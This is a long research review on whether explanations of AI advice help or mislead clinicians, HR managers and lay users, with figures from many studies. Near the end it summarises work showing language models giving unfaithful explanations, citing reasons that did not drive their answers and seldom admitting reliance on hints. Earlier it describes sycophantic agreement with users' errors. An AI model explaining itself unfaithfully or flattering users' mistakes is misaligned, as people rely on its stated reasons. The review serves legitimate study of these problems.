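A better decision is harder to define when a doctor chooses a dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) examines how AI advice affects prescribing in intensive care. If a doctor moves her dose towards the system's recommendation, the recommendation has influenced her, but her patient is not necessarily better off, because competent doctors may reasonably give the same patient different amounts of fluid.

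Researchers can partly get round this by using plainly dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* gave physicians in a simulation invented AI recommendations for fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It classed only extreme overdoses and underdoses as unsafe. The explanations included the five most important inputs, the predicted change in the risk of death if the doctor altered the dose, and the past cases that had most influenced the fictitious system.

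The researchers acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe advice may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop it. A doctor doesn't need an explanation to reject ten times the normal dose. Explanations would be more valuable for advice that is somewhat wrong for a particular patient, but the researchers would have trouble proving that such advice was wrong.

### What clinicians prefer

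Interviews are a cheaper way to evaluate explanations, and clinicians in several interview studies have preferred SHAP. Haas and colleagues interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw three explanations of one prediction for one patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule that used only two laboratory values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked seeing the important values at a glance, and ten said that the chart matched their clinical judgement. The most important feature in the chart was NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as a cardiologist would expect.

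The participants were better at ranking the explanations than at interpreting them. Six at first mistook the three counterfactual rows for one patient's values over time. Seven were unsure about some aspect of the SHAP chart, such as what its values meant, but a short explanation usually cleared this up. Nine responded positively when the interviewers asked what they could learn from the chart about the prediction's reliability, although the contributions would add up in the same way even if the prediction were wrong.

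One participant, a cardiologist, warned that a counterfactual showing a lower risk at a higher haemoglobin level might prompt someone to order a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. Another said that he would consider the SHAP chart when choosing doses of medication and would investigate problems such as anaemia or iron deficiency. Investigating possible anaemia is sensible whatever the model computed, but adjusting a dose because one bar is longer than another would treat an attribution as a cause.

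In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, surgery and oncology. They too preferred feature scores to counterfactuals and to a readable model made of weighted rules. However, some distrusted the simplicity that made the scores attractive. One found them "not believable" for a complex decision, and another asked whether it was really that simple. About half the clinicians asked, unprompted, for background information such as what data the developers had used and how they had validated the model.

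One interviewee said, in effect, that a clinician may trust a device and still feel uneasy about being responsible for a decision she did not reach herself. Röber and colleagues call training crucial to the success of AI in healthcare. They note that Dutch medical education has no compulsory classes on AI, and fear that untrained clinicians will mistake explanations for causes or see only what they expect in a simple chart. The case for training is largely their own argument, since they interviewed clinicians but did not train any.

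Preferences also vary within a specialty. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, showed several kinds of explanation to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. One preferred simple heat maps, another wanted three methods combined, and a third wanted no explanations during procedures. Storås and colleagues concluded that the methods did not meet the requirements for clinical use but could help developers. One method revealed that the network sometimes relied on the tube of the endoscope, or on an inset showing the instrument's position, when classifying an image as normal. Developers have time to investigate such a shortcut, which a doctor can do little about during an examination.

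Trust is another separate outcome, and an increase can be good or bad. The scoping review that counted effects on performance also found ten studies of clinicians' attitudes. Explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four, decreased them in three and had no effect in three. In some cases trust fell because the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is when designers should want it to fall.

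### Preferring an explanation and agreeing with wrong predictions

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), a study from an Italian hospital, shows how far preference and judgement can diverge. Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine watched a training video, and each then assessed ten real COVID-19 patients for whom a system had predicted either admission to hospital or care at home. They saw a SHAP chart, a decision tree that approximated the opaque model, and a Bayesian network, a model of probabilities that developers can inspect directly. Overall, they preferred SHAP. In two sessions where clinicians thought aloud, they spent an average of 17 seconds on it and more than 30 on the tree.

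Each clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five incorrect ones. They knew that some would be incorrect, but on average they agreed with 86%, or 86 of 100 assessments. Only 50 predictions were correct, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones. Even the two clinicians who were sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time.

The study has no comparison group without explanations, so the clinicians might have shown the same apparently severe over-reliance with bare predictions. The five correct predictions at the start may also have increased their trust in the system. The study counted a prediction as incorrect if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. The think-aloud sessions suggest that many of these cases were borderline, so agreeing with the system may have been reasonable.

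The clinicians gave the lowest ratings to the Bayesian network, the only one of the three models that was interpretable by design. This is a further difficulty for Rudin's remedy, although Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their video may have explained this model poorly. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed with only 70% to 80% of predictions, less than most of the others. This fits the competence view, but three people are too few to establish it. General clinical experience did not appear to help, since agreement tended to rise with years of practice.

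### When two explanations conflict

Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, so a hospital that changes its software may get new reasons for the same alerts. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews about such conflicts with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The clinicians looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a deteriorating patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score.

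For each of two patients, participants saw the three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of the first method's list, but the second method left it out. For the other patient, both methods included the relevant vital sign but ranked it differently. This comparison measures how plausible the explanations seem, not how faithfully they reflect what the model computed.

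Most participants were not worried by the conflicts as long as the prediction was accurate, though a few said that ambiguous factors could confuse them. One nurse said that she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. This is sensible for an alert whose main effect is to bring someone to the bedside, since the examination will be much the same whichever factor is listed first. It would be less sensible if the doctor chose a treatment based on that factor.

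Their tolerance also depends on the predictions being correct. Every prediction in the exercise was, but a nurse who receives a real alert on a ward cannot know whether it is. If the two methods disagree, she might look more closely, or she might ignore both. Rahman recommends further research on predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

Rahman also concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a tool and matter less as they gain experience and see that it works. Participants said that trust grows with repeated use and good results, and that junior staff need explanations more. But the researchers did not follow anyone over time. Eleven participants had used decision support without AI and the other three had worked with paper-based systems, so all fourteen were predicting how they would come to treat an AI tool.

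The prediction is plausible if explanations are meant to build trust, because a long record of accurate alerts is better evidence of reliability than a chart. It is less convincing if they are meant to catch errors, because a familiar system still makes mistakes, and an experienced nurse who no longer reads its explanations will not notice a strange one after an update.

### Faults of the explanation and faults of reading

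An explanation is at fault if it lacks what its intended readers need, or presents it in a form they cannot reasonably be expected to follow. The cachexia display is the clearest case, because it consisted of measurements from outside oncology that oncologists could not be expected to know. The counterfactual table for heart failure also misled readers by its layout. Its three rows of laboratory values looked like three visits, and a heading could have prevented the mistake. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level in the table was incompatible with life. Recognizing that error took skill, but the fault lay in the method that generated the table, and no reader could have made that row useful as advice.

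The error is the reader's when they draw a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. The cardiologists who took the SHAP chart as evidence of reliability made this error, and so would a doctor who ordered a transfusion because of a counterfactual. Design can still reduce such errors, for instance by printing the system's measured accuracy beside the chart.

For the most important failures, the studies cannot show whether the explanations or the clinicians were at fault. The clinicians misled by a biased model may have seen explanations that did not make the bias visible, or they may have overlooked signs of it. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Researchers could test this by giving the same displays to people who had learned to look for that kind of bias. If they also missed it,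 the explanations would be at fault. The Italian study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that explanations contributed to the clinicians' agreement at all.

Researchers can also test whether doctors use explanations by replacing them with false ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers did this in ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the features without telling the physicians. If doctors choose equally good doses with shuffled and genuine explanations, they are probably not using the content, even if they like having it. If they choose worse doses with the shuffled explanations, the content is affecting their decisions, but they are failing to notice that it makes no sense.

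## Whether knowledge and training change how explanations are used

In the Italian COVID-19 study, the three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed with fewer of the system's predictions than most of the others did. If the competence view is right, larger studies should similarly find that explanations help people more, or mislead them less, the more they know. That would make knowledge a moderator, a trait that changes the size of an effect, but it would not show that teaching works, because people who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or more careful. To find out what a course does, researchers have to decide at random who takes it.

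### AI literacy among HR managers

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, studied 410 human resources managers in Germany. They recreated a dashboard that a software vendor advertises for ranking job applicants. On the vendor's dashboard, the top candidate has an A grade but matches the required skills much less well than the candidates below, and the screen does not explain why. Most of the dashboards Kalff and Simbeck found in vendors' advertisements did not even indicate that the results came from AI.

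Kalff and Simbeck had each manager assess the dashboard first without any explanation and then with one of three explanations, assigned at random. One listed the features that had influenced the result, without showing how strongly. Another gave counterfactuals under the heading "What if?", and the third described the general criteria the model used to rank applicants.

The managers rated their own AI literacy on 15 items from an established questionnaire, such as whether they could explain in general terms how machine learning works or name weaknesses of AI. Kalff and Simbeck divided the scale into three equal ranges, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group. To measure understanding, they asked the managers to answer yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements about each dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable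 skills". Random guessing would give 1.67 correct answers out of five on average.

The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the managers saw an explanation. An asterisk marks a change that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
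| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only the list of important features clearly helped anyone, and it helped only the highly literate managers. Part of their gain may reflect a low starting score. Before seeing the list, they averaged 1.98 correct answers, barely better than guessing, while highly literate managers in the other two conditions started at 2.29 and 2.48. Random assignment should have made these scores roughly equal, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect a bias. If we measure the gain from the average of the other two scores, it shrinks from 1.37 correct answers to about 0.97, which is still by far the largest in the study.

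The managers also rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on it. All three explanations raised these ratings among managers with medium or high literacy, but not significantly among those with low literacy. The ranking criteria had the most troubling effect, because managers with medium literacy rated the dashboard about half a point higher when it displayed them but answered about half a question fewer correctly.

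Kalff and Simbeck also report that highly literate managers understood less than the others, which they take as a sign of overconfidence. The pattern holds mainly for the dashboard without explanations, where highly literate managers averaged about 2.25 correct answers across the three conditions and the least literate about 2.79. With an explanation, the highly literate did best with important features and counterfactuals, and slightly worse than the others with ranking criteria.

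Overconfidence is a plausible reason for the low starting scores, because the questionnaire cannot distinguish people who know about AI from people who only think they do. The bare dashboard contains so little information that "you can't tell" must sometimes have been the right answer, and people who consider themselves experts may be reluctant to choose it. But this is a guess, because Kalff and Simbeck did not measure the managers' actual knowledge of AI or their confidence in each answer. They recommend that future studies test knowledge instead of asking people to rate it.

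The study also had no group that assessed the same dashboard twice, so fatigue could explain part of the decline in some scores. Kalff and Simbeck tested the change within each literacy group but did not report testing whether the groups changed by different amounts, which is necessary to show that literacy moderates the effect. Even so, the gap is so large that the list of important features probably does help some people more than others. The evidence for counterfactuals is much weaker.

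### When some knowledge of AI misleads

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 US students on an AI course, who had to pass a knowledge test, with 83 people recruited online who knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots trying to fetch supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves in sentences, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

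These numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. The robot took the action with the highest value. The Q-values can therefore show which action the robot would take, but not why that action's estimate was higher than the others.

Both groups tended to give the highest rank to the robot that stated its reasons. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to repair the robot if it failed, although only a small minority worked out how the numbers related to its actions. Some people without an AI background also admired the numbers, and one judged the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

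The students' training seems to have taught them that engineers can work with numbers, but not to ask whether these numbers contained the information they needed. A nurse who has attended one statistics lecture could make the same mistake with the +0.12 beside lactate. However, Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, and nobody in the study had to make a decision based on an explanation. The students were also beginners, and experienced engineers might have been more sceptical.

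In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that estimate the risk of a disease. After each one, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not, and they could answer "cannot infer". For instance, a chart of each biomarker's overall importance to the model does not show whether a biomarker raised or lowered one patient's risk. The models were simple enough to explain faithfully, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for participants' mistakes.

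With a chart of feature importance, 68% of participants correctly judged a statement that the chart could confirm or refute, and 85% did so with a plot of how the prediction varies with two features. Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations could neither confirm nor refute. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not tell. People who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing. For feature importance, those who misread the chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

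More educated participants did slightly better on the four questions about missing information, giving about 0.17 more correct answers for each additional level of education. Self-rated knowledge of machine learning did not significantly predict performance. But 79% of participants reported little or no such knowledge and only seven reported a moderate amount, so the study shows how laypeople read explanations but cannot show what expertise would change.

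### Knowledge of the field

A radiologist can compare the system's output with the scan, and a nurse can compare it with their own examination of the patient, even if neither knows how the system works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much this helps. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

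| Experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. The experiment measured how well radiologists resisted bad advice, but it did not test how well they could evaluate explanations because the suggestions came without any.

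*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging decisions, found that radiologists with more training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). But that estimate comes from only 20 residents, who read written case descriptions instead of images.

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that people could catch a system's errors when making real decisions. They studied child welfare call screeners, who listen to reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the agency should investigate. A system gave the screeners a risk score for each case, but a software fault made some scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

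This is encouraging for the competence view because the screeners were doing their ordinary work and did not know researchers would later study the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them. But the study covered only one workforce and did not compare trained and untrained screeners, so it can't identify the knowledge that helped them or show that a course would teach it.

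In the Italian COVID-19 study, more experienced participants tended to agree with the system more, so experience doesn't always make people question a system. One difference may be that a mammogram often contains enough evidence to contradict a wrong suggestion, while many of the Italian cases were borderline. Field knowledge helps users catch an error if the case contains evidence that conflicts with the advice and they look for it.

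### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Experience takes years to acquire, so hospitals would like to know what a course can achieve. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

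NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unmodified recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians with access to error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those exposed to errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

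That average covers all six cases. If the whole loss occurred in the three cases with errors, it came to about 28 points per case. Even after twenty hours of instruction, including some in critical evaluation, these physicians were susceptible to bad advice.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the course was useless. Let L be the number of points that physicians lose when some of the advice is wrong. The effect of the course on their resistance to errors is then

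effect of training = L(untrained) − L(trained).

Trained physicians in the trial lost an estimated 14.0 points, but the trial had no untrained physicians, so the loss without training is unknown. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented nearly half of the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), states that the aim was to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, and the design is suited to that aim.

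An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap. The researchers trained all the physicians, then randomly chose which of them could use a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The paper cites this result as a reason to teach physicians about AI. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped physicians use the model.

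In a US trial, Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the trial's 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, and concludes that access alone did not reliably help. Comparing this trial with the one in Pakistan doesn't establish that the course caused the much larger gain there. Physicians without a model scored 74% in the US trial and 42.6% in the Pakistani trial, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. The trials also took place in different countries, and the same review reports another trial in which GPT-4 improved 92 physicians' decisions about managing patients by 6.5 points.

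In the earlier Pakistani trial, the language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. Those physicians must have rejected or failed to use some of its good advice, whereas the physicians in the later trial accepted too much bad advice. A course that only taught doctors to be more suspicious might lead them to accept less bad advice but also to use less of the good advice.

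### Shorter lessons and lasting effects

Shorter lessons have had mixed results. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A person who mentions a mistaken belief may get it back as advice that seems to confirm it. When users' errors entered the model's answers this way, their final performance on the task suffered.

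Koyuturk and colleagues taught participants about AI literacy and how to write better prompts. After the instruction, the model repeated participants' incorrect rankings less often and gave better advice, but its answers still contained errors. Participants' new skills helped by changing what the system produced. Better prompting would make no difference with a sepsis alert, because the nurse cannot prompt the system. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that teaching alone may not be enough and that developers also need to change the systems.

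Whether a lesson works can depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The two findings are compatible because a student can learn to ask better questions and use the model more deliberately but still fail to recognise a wrong answer, especially if she doesn't know the subject.

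*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on language models but not how much, which depended mostly on motivation. The paper concludes that teachers should aim for more critical use rather than less use. This agrees with the idea of appropriate reliance, since someone who uses a good system often may be using it well. But the finding is a correlation, and it may arise because students who already write critically learn more about AI.

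*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* found that general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after a tailored course than they had before it. Because the course and the use of AI were introduced together, the comparison can't separate their effects. The participants had volunteered and completed both tests, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, as the paper acknowledges.

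Designers who distrust training often argue that people forget it. The trials with physicians do not test this, because a single 75-minute session cannot show what a doctor will remember six months later. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital placements. The students used AI for diagnosis under the supervision of experienced clinicians.

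Students who engaged more with AI later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher literacy reported stronger critical thinking. The association was weaker for students with little experience of AI. The students rated themselves, and nobody assigned them to use AI more or less, so ambitious students may have both engaged more and given themselves higher ratings. The year-long span is a strength, but the study cannot show that students became better at catching wrong advice, or that a skill taught at the start would have lasted the year.

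### Interfaces that make users think first

Training relies on users remembering to be critical. An interface can instead interrupt quick judgements and prompt users to think the case through, for example by withholding the system's advice until they have entered their own answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. On the ward, the nurse would have to enter his own estimate of the sepsis risk before the system displayed 0.25 and the contributions.

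Some evidence suggests this would work better than showing people another explanation. Ong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Teng and colleagues gave 111 medical students diagnostic questions, with or without explanations from a language model. Correct explanations did not improve the students' accuracy, and plausible but wrong ones reduced it. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) cite research in which people learned more from producing an explanation than from receiving one. They argue that AI explanations should prompt further thought, but they report no experiment of their own.

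In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing functions could reduce over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance, and lists alternatives, including having users decide independently first and delaying the AI's advice. These measures suit decisions with a definite answer better than work such as writing, where constant interruptions would defeat the purpose of the tool.

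Other interfaces do some of the checking for the user. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, and have since reported its results. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

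The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could be quite small, but the trial shows that a change to the screen can improve trained physicians' decisions without requiring them to learn a new skill. Since one group saw all the cues together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light could also falsely reassure physicians if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

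An interface that makes people answer before seeing the advice doesn't depend on a second system, but its benefit depends on whether they use the pause to think. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. In a hospital, such an interface might help the nurses who already think hard about alerts, while the others type in any number to make the advice appear.

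## Whether fluent explanations from language models remove the need for skill

Even if an interface requires the nurse to make an estimate before it shows the sepsis alert, he still has to interpret the table of contributions himself. A language model could do this for him. Beside the 0.25, it might write, "The estimate is high mainly because of this patient's lactate. A recent seizure can also raise lactate. Has he had one?" A nurse who has never heard of a Shapley value could use that explanation, and he wouldn't have to think of the seizure himself. He could also ask what the estimate would be with a typical lactate, and the system could answer in his first language.

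Explanations like this would weaken the competence view considerably, because they would supply the warnings about the method, and even some of the medical knowledge, that the nurse was supposed to have already.

### The proposal for "Explanatory AI"

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, turn this hope into a design programme. They argue that feature attributions answer "How did the algorithm decide?", which matters to developers and auditors, while practitioners want to know "Why does this make sense?" They call systems built to answer the second question Explanatory AI. Such a system would relate a recommendation to professional knowledge, adapt its wording and length to the reader, answer follow-up questions and leave out detail until the reader wants it. Its explanations need not come from any particular model's calculation.

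The researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts. None of the nursing staff said they wanted to know how an algorithm works. They asked for advice that sounded like a colleague's, and some read only the first sentence of a long text. One described trainees from India who still struggled with German, and some staff avoided writing records for fear of making language mistakes. A plain explanation in a familiar language would remove an obstacle for these people that a course in statistics would not.

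An explanation can make sense to its reader but still misrepresent the model or its sources, get the facts wrong or contradict accepted practice. Meske and colleagues would let a system leave out minor factors but never give an unsupported reason, and they want it to withhold explanations it cannot verify. They call technical safeguards "necessary but not sufficient", because an easily understood explanation can cause over-reliance even when it is accurate. Users therefore still need access to the evidence and enough AI literacy to question what they read.

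So even the proposal requires some competence of users. It illustrates its principles with five mock-ups, which have not been tested on anyone. The interviews show what staff would like, but people's preferences have been a poor guide to what helps them. Some nursing staff felt more confident after a short, assured explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic.

### More confidence, more agreement

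Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
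|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. The explanation was a language model's text in one half of the experiment and a heat map in the other, and these results combine both halves. With 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy from the explanation.

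In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups worked on similar puzzles. Those who saw the AI's answer did much better than those who worked alone, but adding a written explanation brought no significant further gain. Students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, so chance could account for that difference.

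*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of a written explanation matters. Its 320 participants, recruited online, used a short table of facts to judge either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a fairly old OpenAI model. Some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

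No explanation style measurably changed accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often. Persuasive ones had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, and the increase tapered off with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found the tone unconvincing. A substantial part of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong predictions separately, so this result needs confirming, but it would explain why agreeing more often with a mostly accurate system did not improve accuracy.

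*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is more favourable to explanations. In it, 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. The researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for that, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.33. As the earlier figures on acceptance showed, the gain came from participants following the system more often. The system was right in 75% of cases and the best group in 66.9%, so every group would have done better on average by accepting all its advice.

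The same experiment shows that people easily read too much into a display. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data. They followed the system more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make a correct answer more likely. When the verdicts conflicted, participants behaved much as if they hadn't seen them.

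### Where written explanations clearly helped

In their third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
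| Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who read the AI's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the answer, with 16 points coming from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The other experiments did not find this gain in correcting wrong answers. These students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

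Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped here because the questions, like the explanations, are in words. A student who reads an explanation of a puzzle has to turn the words back into shapes. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse, since the model that wrote them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had trouble counting shapes and the researchers sometimes had to give it the counts.

The tasks also differ in how much the reader can check. The answer to a logic question follows from the text on the page, so an argument for a wrong answer must contain a faulty step, and a careful reader has a chance of finding it. Whether a student passes a course doesn't follow from a table of facts about him. The explanation that he studies regularly and has never failed a class could be true and sensible even if he failed this one, and reading it more closely would not reveal the error. Used cars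 fall somewhere in between, because buyers can see rust in a photograph but can't deduce the market price from it.

The participants and how they were paid may matter too. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students, who are probably used to following arguments, and paid them for each correct answer. The people who judged incomes, grades and cars received a fixed sum. Explanations helped with logic but not with puzzles, and pay can't be the reason, because the terms were the same in both experiments. But the experiments also used different AI models, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which difference produced the result.

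None of these experiments tested professionals in their own work, where both kinds of claim occur. A doctor can look up whether a guideline advises against a drug for patients with kidney failure, but not whether a patient's vital signs indicate the start of sepsis. The trial in Pakistan with physicians trained to use AI also showed that professional training doesn't guarantee that people will find errors in written advice.

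### The reasons a model states and the reasons it used

When a language model puts another system's sepsis estimate into words, a reader can check the explanation against that system's output. For example, the reader can use the table to check a claim that lactate made the largest contribution. If the language model produced the estimate itself and then explained it, there is no table to check the explanation against.

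The second kind of explanation is less informative than it looks. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, by producing text that fits what came before. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adopts the argument that this process has no access to information about how the answer arose. The explanation tends to be a reason that a sensible person might give for such an answer, whether or not that reason played any part in producing it. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

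Researchers can test for this by adding a detail to the input. Suppose a language model screens job applications, and a researcher adds to one of them that the applicant plays in a women's chess club. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines two quantities for such a test:

I = 1 if the added detail changes the decision, and 0 if it doesn't  
M = 1 if the explanation mentions the detail, and 0 if it doesn't

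The explanation passes if I = M, that is, if it mentions the detail if and only if the detail made a difference. Over many cases, the correlation between I and M measures how faithful the model's explanations are. Suppose the added detail changes 20 of 100 decisions. If the explanations mention it in 4 of those 20 cases and in 16 of the other 80, they mention it 20% of the time whether or not it made a difference. The correlation is zero, so whether an explanation mentions the chess club tells a reader nothing about whether it changed the decision.

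The paper also describes a way to train models to pass the test by rewarding them when I and M match. This could make explanations more faithful, but the test detects only the influence of details that someone thought to add, and only if those details reverse the decision. A detail that turns a strong applicant into a borderline one counts as having no influence.

Many recent models write out long working before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds these models more faithful than others, but far from perfect. In a study it cites by Chen and colleagues, they acknowledged relying on a hint in the question less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good result on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in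 triage. A model can also appear faithful while omitting a key factor.

Even when a model does use its written working, readers can't easily tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model after each step, having it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

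importance = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step).

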